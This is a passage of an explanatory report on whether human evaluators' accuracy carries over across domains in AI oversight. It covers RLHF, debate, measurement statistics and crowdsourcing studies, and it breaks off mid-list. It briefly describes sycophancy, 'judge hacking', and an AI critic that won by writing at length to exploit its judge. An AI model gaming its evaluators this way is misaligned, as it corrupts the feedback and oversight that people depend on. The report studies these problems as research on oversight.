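# Does the accuracy of human evaluators generalize across domains in AI oversight?

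## Why AI oversight depends on who is judging

AI oversight means checking what AI systems do and correcting them when they do it badly. Software does much of the checking, but AI companies also pay people to judge outputs, and their judgments influence how a system behaves and whether the public gets to use it. An *evaluator* is a person who judges AI outputs, usually called a worker or an annotator in studies of online piecework and a judge in experiments on debate.

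An evaluator's *accuracy* is the share of their judgments that match a known correct answer. A company can measure it by mixing in questions it already knows the answers to, but the score only describes performance on that material. Someone who reliably finds errors in computer code may not find them in medical advice or in the write-up of a safety experiment. If accuracy carries over, a company can identify good evaluators once and use them widely. Otherwise, it has to test them again in every *domain* (a class of judgments that share subject matter, task format and typical errors), and in some domains nobody has an answer key to test them with.

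### How a person's verdict reaches the model

Human judgments shape AI systems most directly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs are scored, and training shifts the system towards whatever scored well. A language model produces far too many outputs for people to score each one, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what people would prefer, and use its predictions as the scores. People contribute by comparing pairs of outputs and picking the better one. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), this format helps with the inconsistency of direct numerical scores.

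The standard formula, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives it, turns the reward model's scores into a prediction about the evaluator's choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two outputs, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that the evaluator prefers $y_1$. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when $y_1$ scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores, and they can repeat the process with new comparisons of the updated model's outputs.

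The formula does not account for whether the evaluator was right. If evaluators pick the truly better output with probability $p$ on some type of question, then given enough comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the better output's score minus the worse one's settles near $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This gap is about 2.2 when evaluators are right 90% of the time, 0.4 at 60%, and −0.4 at 40%, where training steers the model towards the worse output. Random mistakes therefore weaken the training signal without reversing it, while a mistake that most evaluators share can reverse it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists several sources of systematic human error in training, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes the familiar case of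 sycophancy, in which human judgments can favor answers that flatter or agree with the reader.

Companies turn to experts for judgments that require training most people lack. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who had reviewed over 700,000 example responses by June 2026, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Their feedback informs rubrics. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a rubric as a list of criteria for a good response, each worth positive or negative points. The grader marks which criteria the response meets. Other people or models can apply the same rubric, so one physician's view of what a good answer contains may determine many grades.

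Audits happen while an AI system is in use. In AI control, researchers try to keep a possibly untrustworthy AI system from doing harm by monitoring it and restricting what it can do. Automated filters screen the system's activity first, and AISI expects that a person will eventually need to confirm any costly response to what they flag. Nearly everything the auditor reviews is fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive, and the auditor may never have seen the code before.

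Developers have begun to replace some human feedback with feedback from other AI models. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that safety frameworks and regulations still list human oversight as a requirement.

### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Each of these methods becomes less reliable when the evaluator cannot tell a good output from a bad one. For example, someone reading a long program may not know whether it will run. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided, usually by reducing a hard judgment to easier ones that people can make reliably. These methods are still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

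*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one such method, called *debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday destination. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller, as judge, does not have to think of either point, only to see which one settles the matter. The hope is that a debater who defends a falsehood will eventually meet an objection it cannot answer.

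The 2018 proposal supports this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge working alone can settle questions in NP, roughly those where a short proof of the answer exists and is easy to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, which contains NP and appears to be far larger. But the judge in this analogy is an algorithm that checks each step without error. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate's success in practice depends on empirical questions about people.

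In *consultancy*, a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge questions it before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) established consultancy as the comparison condition for debate experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) treats it as a stand-in for ordinary human feedback, where nobody argues the other side either.

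An oversight protocol can change what a human has to judge, but it still depends on that human's judgment. Pointing out a flaw doesn't help if the judge doesn't recognize it as a flaw. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), protocols that split a large task into parts assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. In difficult research, however, experts will probably still disagree about some parts.

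### The question Irving and Askell asked

Irving and Askell wrote their 2019 paper to persuade social scientists to work on AI safety. They argued that much of the uncertainty was about people, and that only experiments on people could resolve it. The third of their seven open questions was "Does judge ability generalize across domains?" If ability in one domain doesn't transfer to others, they reasoned, there is little reason to be confident that it will transfer to the new questions and arguments that a highly capable AI debater would raise. They considered transfer necessary for trusting debate as a method of alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people want), especially on questions with no independent source of truth.

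They distinguished ability from knowledge. They noted that expertise often fails to generalize, but suggested that the ability to evaluate arguments might. They gave no evidence for this, but it fits the design of debate, where the debaters are meant to supply the facts and the judge mainly has to notice when an account contradicts itself or conflicts with something anyone can look up.

An informal trial by Irving and Askell suggests that a judge's skill and knowledge may be hard to separate. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who picked the lying debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, unaware of this, never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, on quantum computing, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest side. Irving and Askell did not offer these trials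 as data.

Irving and Askell based their optimistic scenario on forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had identified amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than their peers year after year. Irving and Askell imagined finding, training or assembling "superjudges" in the same way. They noted, however, that forecasts can eventually be checked against events, while debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth. If there were one, developers could train on it directly. Experimenters therefore have to start with questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, then work towards complex questions that involve values.

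They also considered what happens if the judge is not good enough. On their *threshold model*, debate would help judges above some level of ability and mislead those below it, because it amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. For example, if a biased judge is willing to give up the bias once it is exposed, an honest debater can improve the verdict by exposing it. But if the judge is happy to hear the bias confirmed, the winning strategy is to confirm it, and the verdict gets worse than it would have been without a debate.

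Irving and Askell called this model only an intuition, and they did not know which side of the threshold people are on. They wrote that the region in between might be very wide, or that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them. The second possibility matters for transfer because a judge could clear the threshold in one domain and, with the same skill, miss it in the next. As a fallback, they suggested that developers can prevent AI systems from pretending to answer questions on topics where people turn out not to be good judges.

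### What has changed since 2019

When Irving and Askell wrote, no AI system could hold a real debate in ordinary language, so they proposed using human experts as debaters until one could. This is no longer necessary. Carro and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological topics before human judges who were not experts in them. More importantly, models now outperform most people on many of the tasks that people evaluate them on.

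In one medical example, OpenAI asked physicians to write responses to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with responses from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to all free ChatGPT users, above the physicians on every criterion, including accuracy, completeness and communication. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs and failed to ask for needed context less often than the physicians did.

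According to the panel's own ratings, physicians were grading work better than what physicians produce. The ratings may still be right, since recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one. But any blind spot that physicians share could affect both the ratings and the rubrics, and an error the graders cannot see could reach many of the more than 230 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT every week. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) raises the general concern that human feedback may become unreliable as models begin to surpass the people meant to supervise them.

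### Four premises behind trusting a tested evaluator

A natural response is to choose the evaluators more carefully. Imagine a company that tests 200 people on finding bugs in code, keeps the best 20, and sets them to judge medical answers and, later, plans for long-term research. The company's trust in those 20 people rests on four premises:

1. Evaluators differ in true accuracy, not only in luck.
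2. The differences carry over to other domains where someone can check the answers.
3. The differences carry over to questions that nobody can check.
4. The differences persist when developers have trained the AI to win evaluators' approval.

Premise 1 is needed because a test always produces a top 20, even when everyone has the same ability. If each of the 200 candidates has a 70% chance of getting any question right on a 20-question test, about seven will score 18 or better by chance, and the company will wrongly conclude that they are more able than the rest.

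Researchers can test Premise 2 directly by having the same people judge code and medical answers, scoring their judgments against answer keys, and checking whether the same people are the most accurate in both domains. Premise 2 could fail even if Premise 1 holds, for instance if finding bugs depends mostly on knowing the programming language.

The company relies on Premise 3 when its 20 evaluators move to the research plans. The plans have no answer key, so nobody can score the evaluators' judgments of them. Any support for the premise has to be extrapolated from domains where checking is possible.

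Under Premise 4, the evaluators who did best on the company's test would keep their lead over the others when judging a model trained to win evaluators' approval. This premise could fail even on code, the domain of the test, because it concerns where the outputs come from. A model's mistakes ordinarily don't depend on who will read them, but the mistakes that survive training for approval are the ones evaluators let through. Carro and colleagues call the exploitation of a judge's biases *judge hacking*. It has appeared readily when the judge is an AI model. In preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the AI critic learned to win by writing at great length because the judge favored long text, and the researchers had to impose a word limit.

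All four premises are about how judges compare with one another, so they could all be true even if the best of the 200 falls below the threshold that Irving and Askell had in mind. How many of the premises a company needs depends on the job. Premises 1 and 2 are enough if it is staffing a panel to grade checkable medical answers from a model that nobody has trained on evaluators' approval. It needs all four if it wants human judges to supervise an AI system on open research questions and plans to train the system on their verdicts.

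## What it means for accuracy to generalize, and how to measure it

If each of the company's 200 candidates could judge an unlimited number of code samples and medical answers, luck would average out, and each person's scores would equal their true accuracy on code and on medicine. Whether accuracy generalizes depends on how strongly those two accuracies correlate across people.

It helps to split true accuracy into three parts:

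$$A_{pd} = \mu_d + g_p + s_{pd}$$

Here $\mu_d$ is the average accuracy of all evaluators in domain $d$, $g_p$ is the part of person $p$'s difference from average that is the same in every domain, and $s_{pd}$ is the part specific to domain $d$. Suppose evaluators average 70% on code and 65% on medical answers. Someone with a general component of +3 points, and specific components of +4 for code and −2 for medicine, has a true accuracy of 77% on code and 66% on medicine. This person would probably be selected by a coding test, but their advantage over the average evaluator would fall from 7 points on code to 1 point on medical work.

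Write $\sigma_g^2$ for the variance of the general component across people and $\sigma_s^2$ for the variance of the specific one. If the specific components are unrelated to each other and to $g_p$, and people differ equally widely in every domain, the cross-domain correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2}$$

At 1, the same people lead in every domain by the same margin, and at 0, a person's standing in one domain doesn't predict their standing in another. So accuracy generalizes to the extent that the general component dominates. But the general component is only a statistical quantity, and the formula would be the same whether it consisted of care, intelligence, fluent English or a habit of looking things up.

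The correlation also doesn't measure average accuracy, $\mu_d$. If average accuracy falls from 85% in one domain to 55% in another, the same evaluators may still rank highest but do little better than guessing on yes/no questions.

### Similar tasks, different subjects and questions without answers

Two tasks can belong to the same subject, such as finding bugs in two kinds of Python program, or to different subjects, such as code and medicine. The difference matters because the specific component has two parts, one for the subject and one for the particular task. Suppose the variance in true accuracy is 0.0025 (a standard deviation, or SD, of 5 percentage points), with 0.0010 from the general component, 0.0007 from the subject and 0.0008 from the task. Two tasks in one subject share the general and subject parts, so true accuracies on them correlate at 0.0017/0.0025 = 0.68. Tasks in different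 subjects share only the general part, so the correlation falls to 0.0010/0.0025 = 0.40. A company that checked its coding test only against other coding tasks would find the correlation of 0.68 and could easily mistake it for evidence that the test predicts accuracy in medicine.

Researchers can't measure evaluators' accuracy on questions without an answer key, so they can't estimate how it correlates with accuracy on other questions. They can check whether evaluators agree, but people who share a misconception also agree. The closest available test uses questions that have known answers but are very hard for the evaluators. If the correlation with accuracy on easier questions fell steadily as the questions got harder, that would be a reason to distrust the evaluators on open questions. If it didn't fall, trusting them would be somewhat more reasonable.

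### Two models from educational testing

Educational testers have long had a version of this problem, because a student who writes a good essay on one prompt may write a poor one on the next. Their main tool for it is *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 and which Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, review. It divides the variance in test scores among its sources. For an evaluator $p$ answering question $i$ in domain $d$, with a score $X$ of 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one, the division is

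$$X_{pdi} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_d + \nu_{pd} + \nu_{i(d)} + e_{pdi}$$

The person effect $\nu_p$ is the general component from before, and the person-by-domain effect $\nu_{pd}$ is the specific one. The remaining terms are the overall mean, the difficulty of the domain, the difficulty of the question within it, and a residual that includes luck. If each person answers $n_i$ questions in each of $n_d$ domains, the *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variance in their average scores that comes from the general component, leaving out difficulty, which is the same for everyone:

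$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{pd}^2/n_d + \sigma_e^2/(n_d n_i)}$$

Adding questions shrinks only the last term. With one domain, as the number of questions grows, the coefficient approaches $\sigma_p^2/(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_{pd}^2)$, which is the cross-domain correlation. A longer coding test therefore cannot make up for the lack of a medical test.

*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) uses an invented writing test in which the variance is 0.25 for persons, 0.15 for person-by-prompt and 0.04 for person-by-rater. The person-by-prompt variance reflects how much the students' rank order changes from one prompt to another. With three prompts and two raters, the coefficient is 0.74 for ranking students. It drops to 0.68 for comparing them with a fixed standard, because an unusually hard set of prompts or a strict rater then counts as error too.

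How consistently people rank across conditions varies widely between studies. In *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, differences between writers made up 31.1% of the variance and writer-by-task differences 9.6%, which implies a correlation of about 0.76 between two essay tasks. Rankings were less consistent in an example from Shavelson and Webb, in which two interviewers assessed anxiety in 20 disaster survivors. The variance between survivors was 1.84 and the survivor-by-interviewer variance was 1.82, so changing the interviewer could reorder the survivors considerably, although an estimate from two interviewers is rough.

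Percentages have another weakness, which is that they depend on how hard the questions are. *Item response theory* deals with this by modeling each answer separately. Its simplest version, the *Rasch model*, gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_p$ is the person's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty. This is the same S-shaped curve that reward models use to predict preferences, with ability minus difficulty in place of the gap between two scores. A person whose ability is one unit above the difficulty is right 73% of the time. To study transfer, researchers can give each person a separate ability for each domain and estimate how those abilities correlate. (On yes/no questions they may also need to add a floor, since someone who guesses is right half the time however hard the question is.)

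### Why raw correlations mislead

If we measure transfer by testing people in two domains and correlating their scores, tests of ordinary length will make it look much weaker than it is.

Take 50 yes/no questions per domain, a mean accuracy of 0.70, and a true spread between people of 0.05 (SD). The true variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. Luck adds a variance of about 0.70 × 0.30 / 50 = 0.0042. *Reliability*, the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences, is

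$$\frac{0.0025}{0.0025 + 0.0042} \approx 0.37$$

Nearly two thirds of the variation in scores is luck. Since luck in one domain is unrelated to luck in the other, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{r_{xx} r_{yy}}$, where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two tests. Here that factor is 0.37, so a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.15. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 336 questions per domain.

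| Questions per domain | Variance from luck | Reliability | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0105 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.0042 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 336 | 0.0006 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

These numbers are sensitive to the assumed spread. If the true SD were 0.10, 50 questions would give a reliability of 0.70, and 84 would be enough for 0.80. Researchers can estimate the true spread by subtracting the variance due to luck from the observed variance, as the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo did for lie-detection scores.

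Psychologists have the same problem with tests of inhibition, the ability to suppress a habitual response. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, analyzed 24 such tasks and found that random variation between trials was typically about eight times the true spread between people, close to the ratio of about nine in the worked example. When they simulated 200 people with typical values, a true correlation of 0.78 appeared as 0.33. Yang and Rouder (2026) point out in *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology* that only more trials per person reduce this bias. Testing more people makes the estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to the true correlation.

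The standard remedy, due to the psychologist Charles Spearman, is to divide the observed correlation by the same factor:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

In the example, dividing 0.15 by 0.37 recovers the 0.40. But the division also magnifies sampling error. With 200 people, an observed correlation of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.28. After correction, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.76, or from almost no transfer to strong transfer. Even that interval is too narrow, because the calculation assumes the reliabilities are known exactly. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (2019) notes that a published method for computing such intervals makes this assumption.

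Random measurement errors alone can push the corrected value above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Rouder and colleagues simulated data with a true correlation of 0.80 and purely random errors, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, with about 10% above 1. Schumacker (1996), in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting values above 1 as 1.0, but goes too far in taking them as a sign that the errors are not random.

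Schumacker also repeats the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's warning that the correction does not improve a test's predictive power. A company that picks people by their 50-question coding scores has to use scores that are partly luck. Those scores would correlate at only about 0.24 with true accuracy on medicine, even though true accuracy in the two domains correlates at 0.40.

*Hierarchical models* are the main alternative. They use every individual answer as data and estimate luck and the differences between people together. In a synthetic example from *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* (Rouder and Mehrvarz, 2026), such a model pulled 200 people's average response times towards the group mean, which cut the typical error from 71 to 60 milliseconds. The gain is less impressive for correlations. Rouder and colleagues simulated 200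 people with 100 trials per condition and a true correlation of 0.2, and their model's estimates still ranged from −0.29 to 0.58. The model's advantage is that it also measures the uncertainty in its estimates. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in 89% of runs, so they were only slightly too narrow.

Researchers also have to specify in advance roughly how much people vary. Yang and Rouder found that with a common type of assumption, the inverse Wishart prior, underestimating this variation inflated the correlations and overestimating it deflated them. An alternative, the LKJ prior, largely avoided this problem but can take orders of magnitude longer to compute.

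Low reliability is a problem for the few direct estimates that exist. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, had volunteers answer yes/no questions about images of animals, planes and flowers. The estimated correlations between accuracy on pairs of tasks ranged from 0.10 (red foxes and Lenten roses) to 0.69 (clownfish and petunias), which they explain by the features people have to notice in each task, such as color and shape. However, the two groups had only 27 and 35 people, and their estimation algorithm started from randomly chosen correlations. The clownfish result looks especially doubtful, because mean accuracy on clownfish was 0.88 with an SD of 0.10, apparently from ten questions per person, and luck alone would produce an SD of about 0.10. The volunteers may not have differed in clownfish skill at all,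 in which case it could not correlate with petunia skill.

### Screened evaluators, easy questions and lenient judges

A long test does not remove every source of error. One that remains is *range restriction*, which arises when the people in a study have already passed a screening. Suppose the company studies transfer only among the 20 people it kept. They are all good at code, so their differences on code are small compared with everything else that affects their medical scores. If screening shrinks the SD of accuracy on code to a fraction $u$ of what it was, a correlation of $\rho$ among all candidates becomes

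$$\rho' = \frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

among those who remain. Keeping the top tenth of a normal distribution makes $u$ about 0.41, which turns a correlation of 0.40 into 0.18. That is the figure with perfect measurement. On fresh 50-question tests, the researchers would see about 0.03 and probably conclude that nothing transfers. Unscreened pools can have the opposite problem, because people who click at random do badly in every domain and so push the correlation up.

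Easy questions cause *ceiling effects*. In the Rasch model, a half-unit advantage in ability raises accuracy from 70% to 79% on questions of medium difficulty, but only from 95% to 97% on easy ones. If people differ in ability as much as in the worked example but average 95%, the reliability of a 50-question test falls from 0.37 to 0.12, and reaching 0.8 would take about 1,500 questions. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports a ceiling effect in scores given to AI models. The generalizability coefficient for one dimension, safety calibration, was only 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum and so differed little, not because the raters disagreed unusually often.

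A habit of answering "correct" can also pass for skill. *Signal detection theory* separates the two using an evaluator's hit rate $H$, the share of flawed outputs they flag, and their false-alarm rate $F$, the share of sound outputs they flag:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx1$. *Sensitivity*, $d'$, measures how well the person tells flawed outputs from sound ones, and it is zero for someone who flags both equally often. The *criterion*, $c$, measures their bias toward one answer, and a positive value means they tend to call outputs correct.

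| Evaluator | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy when 10% are flawed | Accuracy when 50% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 77% |
| Lenient | 31% | 7% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 87% | 62% |

The lenient evaluator misses more than two thirds of the flaws but still scores much higher when flaws are rare. Someone who approved everything without reading it would score even higher, at 90%. If the company tests people in two domains where 10% of outputs are flawed, lenient people will score well in both, so the scores will correlate even if nobody's ability to find flaws has transferred. If flaws are rare in one domain and common in the other, leniency raises scores in the first and lowers them in the second, which can hide real transfer.

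Making half of the test outputs flawed reduces the effect of leniency on the score, but researchers should still correlate $d'$ and $c$ separately. Asking evaluators to pick the better of two outputs prevents this effect, since they cannot approve both. A habit of picking the first output can still distort individual answers, so researchers should randomize the order.

### A study that would answer the question

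The same people would have to judge outputs in several domains, with many gold questions (questions with known answers) in each. Four domains are enough for a first attempt. Two coding tasks and two medical tasks, for example, would let researchers estimate transfer both within a field and between fields. Shavelson and Webb report that Cronbach and colleagues usually recommended testing every person under every condition, because only that design lets researchers estimate every source of variance. They also warn that such estimates are unstable in samples of ordinary size. The variance between persons, which is the general component, is harder to estimate precisely than the residual.

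Researchers should keep each evaluator's individual answers as well as the total scores. With only one score per evaluator in each domain, they can't tell whether a low correlation between domains comes from domain-specific skill or from luck.

A participant who answers 336 questions in each of four domains makes 1,344 judgments, which takes about 45 hours at two minutes each. With 200 participants and a true correlation of 0.40, the corrected estimate for a pair of domains would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.55, treating the reliabilities as known. A thousand people answering 50 questions per domain would give almost the same interval with fewer total judgments. Adding people makes the corrected correlation more precise, but it does not remove the bias in the raw one. The shorter test would be enough to find out whether accuracy generalizes, but too noisy to show which individuals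 are good evaluators or to predict how accurate a particular person will be in a new domain.

Participants should not see the right answers until the end, because a study that reveals them earlier would partly measure how fast people learn. Sun and colleagues revealed the answers after each batch, and in one of their groups average accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.79 after ten questions. The questions should also be hard enough that scores don't cluster near the maximum, and the researchers should report what screening the participants had already passed.

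Finally, the study should measure people's accuracy without help separately from their accuracy with an AI assistant. Suppose all evaluators are right 70% of the time in both code and medicine when working alone, but differ in how much they rely on the assistant. If the assistant is right 85% of the time in both subjects, those who always follow it score 85% in both, and those who ignore it score 70% in both. The assisted scores then correlate strongly across the two subjects, even though all the evaluators judge equally well. If the assistant is right 85% of the time on code but only 55% on medicine, those who rely on it more score higher on code and lower on medicine, so the correlation is negative. To separate reliance from judgment, the study should have each participant answer a random half of the questions alone and the other half with the assistant.

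## Diligence and task skill among crowd workers

Crowdsourcing platforms are well suited to studying whether accuracy transfers between tasks, because the same people do many kinds of short task and the people who post the tasks often know some of the answers. Most of this research uses Amazon Mechanical Turk, where requesters post small jobs, such as labeling photographs, and workers choose which ones to do for a small payment.

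A worker who does well on two different jobs may have the skill that each one needs. Or they may just read the instructions and look at every item, which many people don't. A rough formula shows why the difference matters:

$$A = a\,k + (1-a)\,c$$

Here $A$ is the worker's accuracy, $a$ is the share of items they attend to, $k$ is their accuracy on those items, and $c$ is the accuracy of a careless click. On yes/no questions, careless clicks are right half the time. If attentive people get 90% of the questions right, a diligent worker who attends to every item scores 90%, and a careless one who attends to 70% of them scores 78%. If the questions are so hard that attentive people get only 60% right, the scores are 60% and 57%. If the questions are misleading, so that attentive people get 40% right, the diligent worker scores 40% and the careless one 43%. Diligence could therefore carry over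 perfectly from one domain to the next and still add very little to accuracy in the new one.

### Stable quality within one task

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analyzed about nine million annotations that Mechanical Turk workers had produced over periods of three to nine months. Some workers described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about images, and some checked other people's questions and answers. Hata and colleagues expected quality to fall as people got tired or learned how little they could get away with. It hardly moved. Among people who completed at least 100 batches of work, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% on descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% on question writing, and from 88.1% to 89.0% on checking. (These figures rest on majority votes by workers, so for the checking task they strictly measure agreement. In a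 sample of 1,000 descriptions and answers, the majority matched the researchers' own verdict 98.2% of the time.)

Because quality was so steady, early work predicted later work. For question writers who completed at least 200 batches, accuracy on the first five batches (70 question-answer pairs) predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Guessing the pool's average for everyone gave an error of 6.9 points.

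This is good evidence for Premise 1, that evaluators differ in more than luck. Predicting each worker's accuracy from their early scores instead of the pool average halved the error. If all the workers had the same true accuracy, the early scores would only have added noise. The result does not test Premise 2, that the differences carry over to other domains, because the early and late work came from the same task. Twenty-five people did at least 100 batches of each of the three tasks, but Hata and colleagues did not report whether the same people were the most accurate on each. That comparison would have been imprecise anyway, because with 25 people an observed correlation of 0.40 would have had a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69.

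Hata and colleagues also ran an experiment on why workers are so consistent. They gave 1,134 people a checking task with a few attention checks mixed in, and rejected work from anyone whose score on recent attention checks fell below a threshold, which was 96% for some workers and 70% for others. Half of each group could see their score and the threshold. The attention checks were deliberately obvious (one paired the phrase "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress), so they measured attention much more than skill.

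Workers who knew that 70% accuracy was enough averaged 93.6%, while those who knew they needed 96% averaged 95.2%. The threshold had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, but it did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the strict threshold and could see their score, 200 quit once they fell below it. So people seem to bring a fairly fixed level of care to a given task, and a requester who raises the standard mostly changes who is left. The experiment used only one task, so it did not test whether someone brings the same level of care to a different one.

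Accuracy scores also miss some kinds of laziness. About 7% of the long-term workers who described images came to write the same few generic sentences for almost every picture. Their accuracy stayed high because the sentences were true.

### A hard test that improved work on an easier task

Requesters often screen workers with a *qualification test*, a short set of gold questions that workers must pass before starting the job. Writing a new test for every job is expensive, so Morinaga, Saito and colleagues tried using one task's test to screen workers for another (*Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, 2020).

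Both tasks used images from cameras on cattle farms. In the easier one, workers said whether a balloon-like object (part of the fetal membranes) was visible near a cow's rear. In the harder one, they said whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, picked one of four labels according to how many cows the image showed and how much of them was hidden. To pass the screening test, workers had to label eight of ten images correctly for the balloon task and five of seven for the mounting task. Morinaga and colleagues also recruited a group with no screening and a group who held Amazon's Masters badge, which the company awards to selected workers without publishing clear criteria. Three workers labeled each image, and an algorithm combined their labels, giving more weight to workers it estimated to be more able. The accuracies below are for the combined labels, with the number of workers in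 parentheses.

| Task | No screening | Masters badge | Passed balloon test | Passed mounting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon (easier) | 0.913 (194) | 0.944 (24) | 0.932 (26) | 0.964 (16) |
| Mounting (harder) | 0.645 (40) | 0.528 (26) | 0.717 (17) | 0.761 (19) |

Morinaga and colleagues expected workers to be screened best by a test on the same task as the job. This was true for the mounting task, but on the balloon task, workers who had passed the mounting test did better than those who had passed the balloon test. The difficulty of the test mattered more than its similarity to the job. Averaged over the two tasks, accuracy was 0.847 with a matching test and 0.841 with a mismatched one, compared with 0.863 for workers who passed the mounting test and 0.825 for those who passed the balloon test.

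Qualification tests may partly measure abilities that don't depend on the task, such as diligence. The design of the tests supports this reading. Someone who guesses at random passes the balloon test about 5.5% of the time, but the mounting test, which has five labels, only about 0.5% of the time. The mounting test may therefore have been better at keeping out people who click without looking, which would help on any task.

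Screening also raised accuracy more on the harder task, but this doesn't show that the tests picked out skill. By the formula above, a test that screened purely for diligence would produce the same pattern. In the balloon task, 81% of the images had no balloon, so a worker who always clicked "no" would be right 81% of the time, and carelessness reduced accuracy only a little. In the mounting task, the most common label covered only 43% of the images, so carelessness reduced accuracy much more.

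The Masters result is harder to explain. Badge holders did well on the balloon task but worse than unscreened workers on the cattle-mounting task. Morinaga and colleagues conclude that the badge may not be enough for difficult tasks that need some domain knowledge. That could explain why badge holders did no better than unscreened workers, but not why they did worse, since the unscreened workers had no obvious reason to know more about cattle.

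The gain may be due to chance, because the groups were small. Morinaga and colleagues report that every screened group differed significantly from the unscreened one, but their statistical test is based on the number of images and doesn't account for how few people labeled them. The 16 workers who passed the mounting test supplied three labels for each of 2,000 balloon images, about 375 labels per person, so one or two unusually good workers could account for much of the gain. The two tests also differed in length and pass mark as well as difficulty. Both tasks were about cattle and used similar images from the same requester. The experiment gives some reason to think that a test can work for a closely related task, but a company that moves its evaluators from code to medicine needs the test to work across a much larger difference between tasks.

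### What a record in other domains adds

Sun and colleagues used their estimated correlations between image domains, discussed in the previous section, to choose workers. They tested whether volunteers' records in earlier domains help identify who will do best on a new flower. One group had a record of judging pictures of elephants, clownfish and planes, and had to recognize petunias. The other had a record on Peruvian lilies, red foxes and English marigolds, and had to recognize Lenten roses.

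Their model treats each worker's true accuracies in the three earlier domains and the new one as a single draw from a *multivariate normal distribution*. This is the bell curve extended to several quantities at once, and it is described by an average and a spread for each domain and a correlation for each pair of domains. The method works as follows:

1. It starts with the averages and spreads in the earlier domains, and with random guesses for the correlations.
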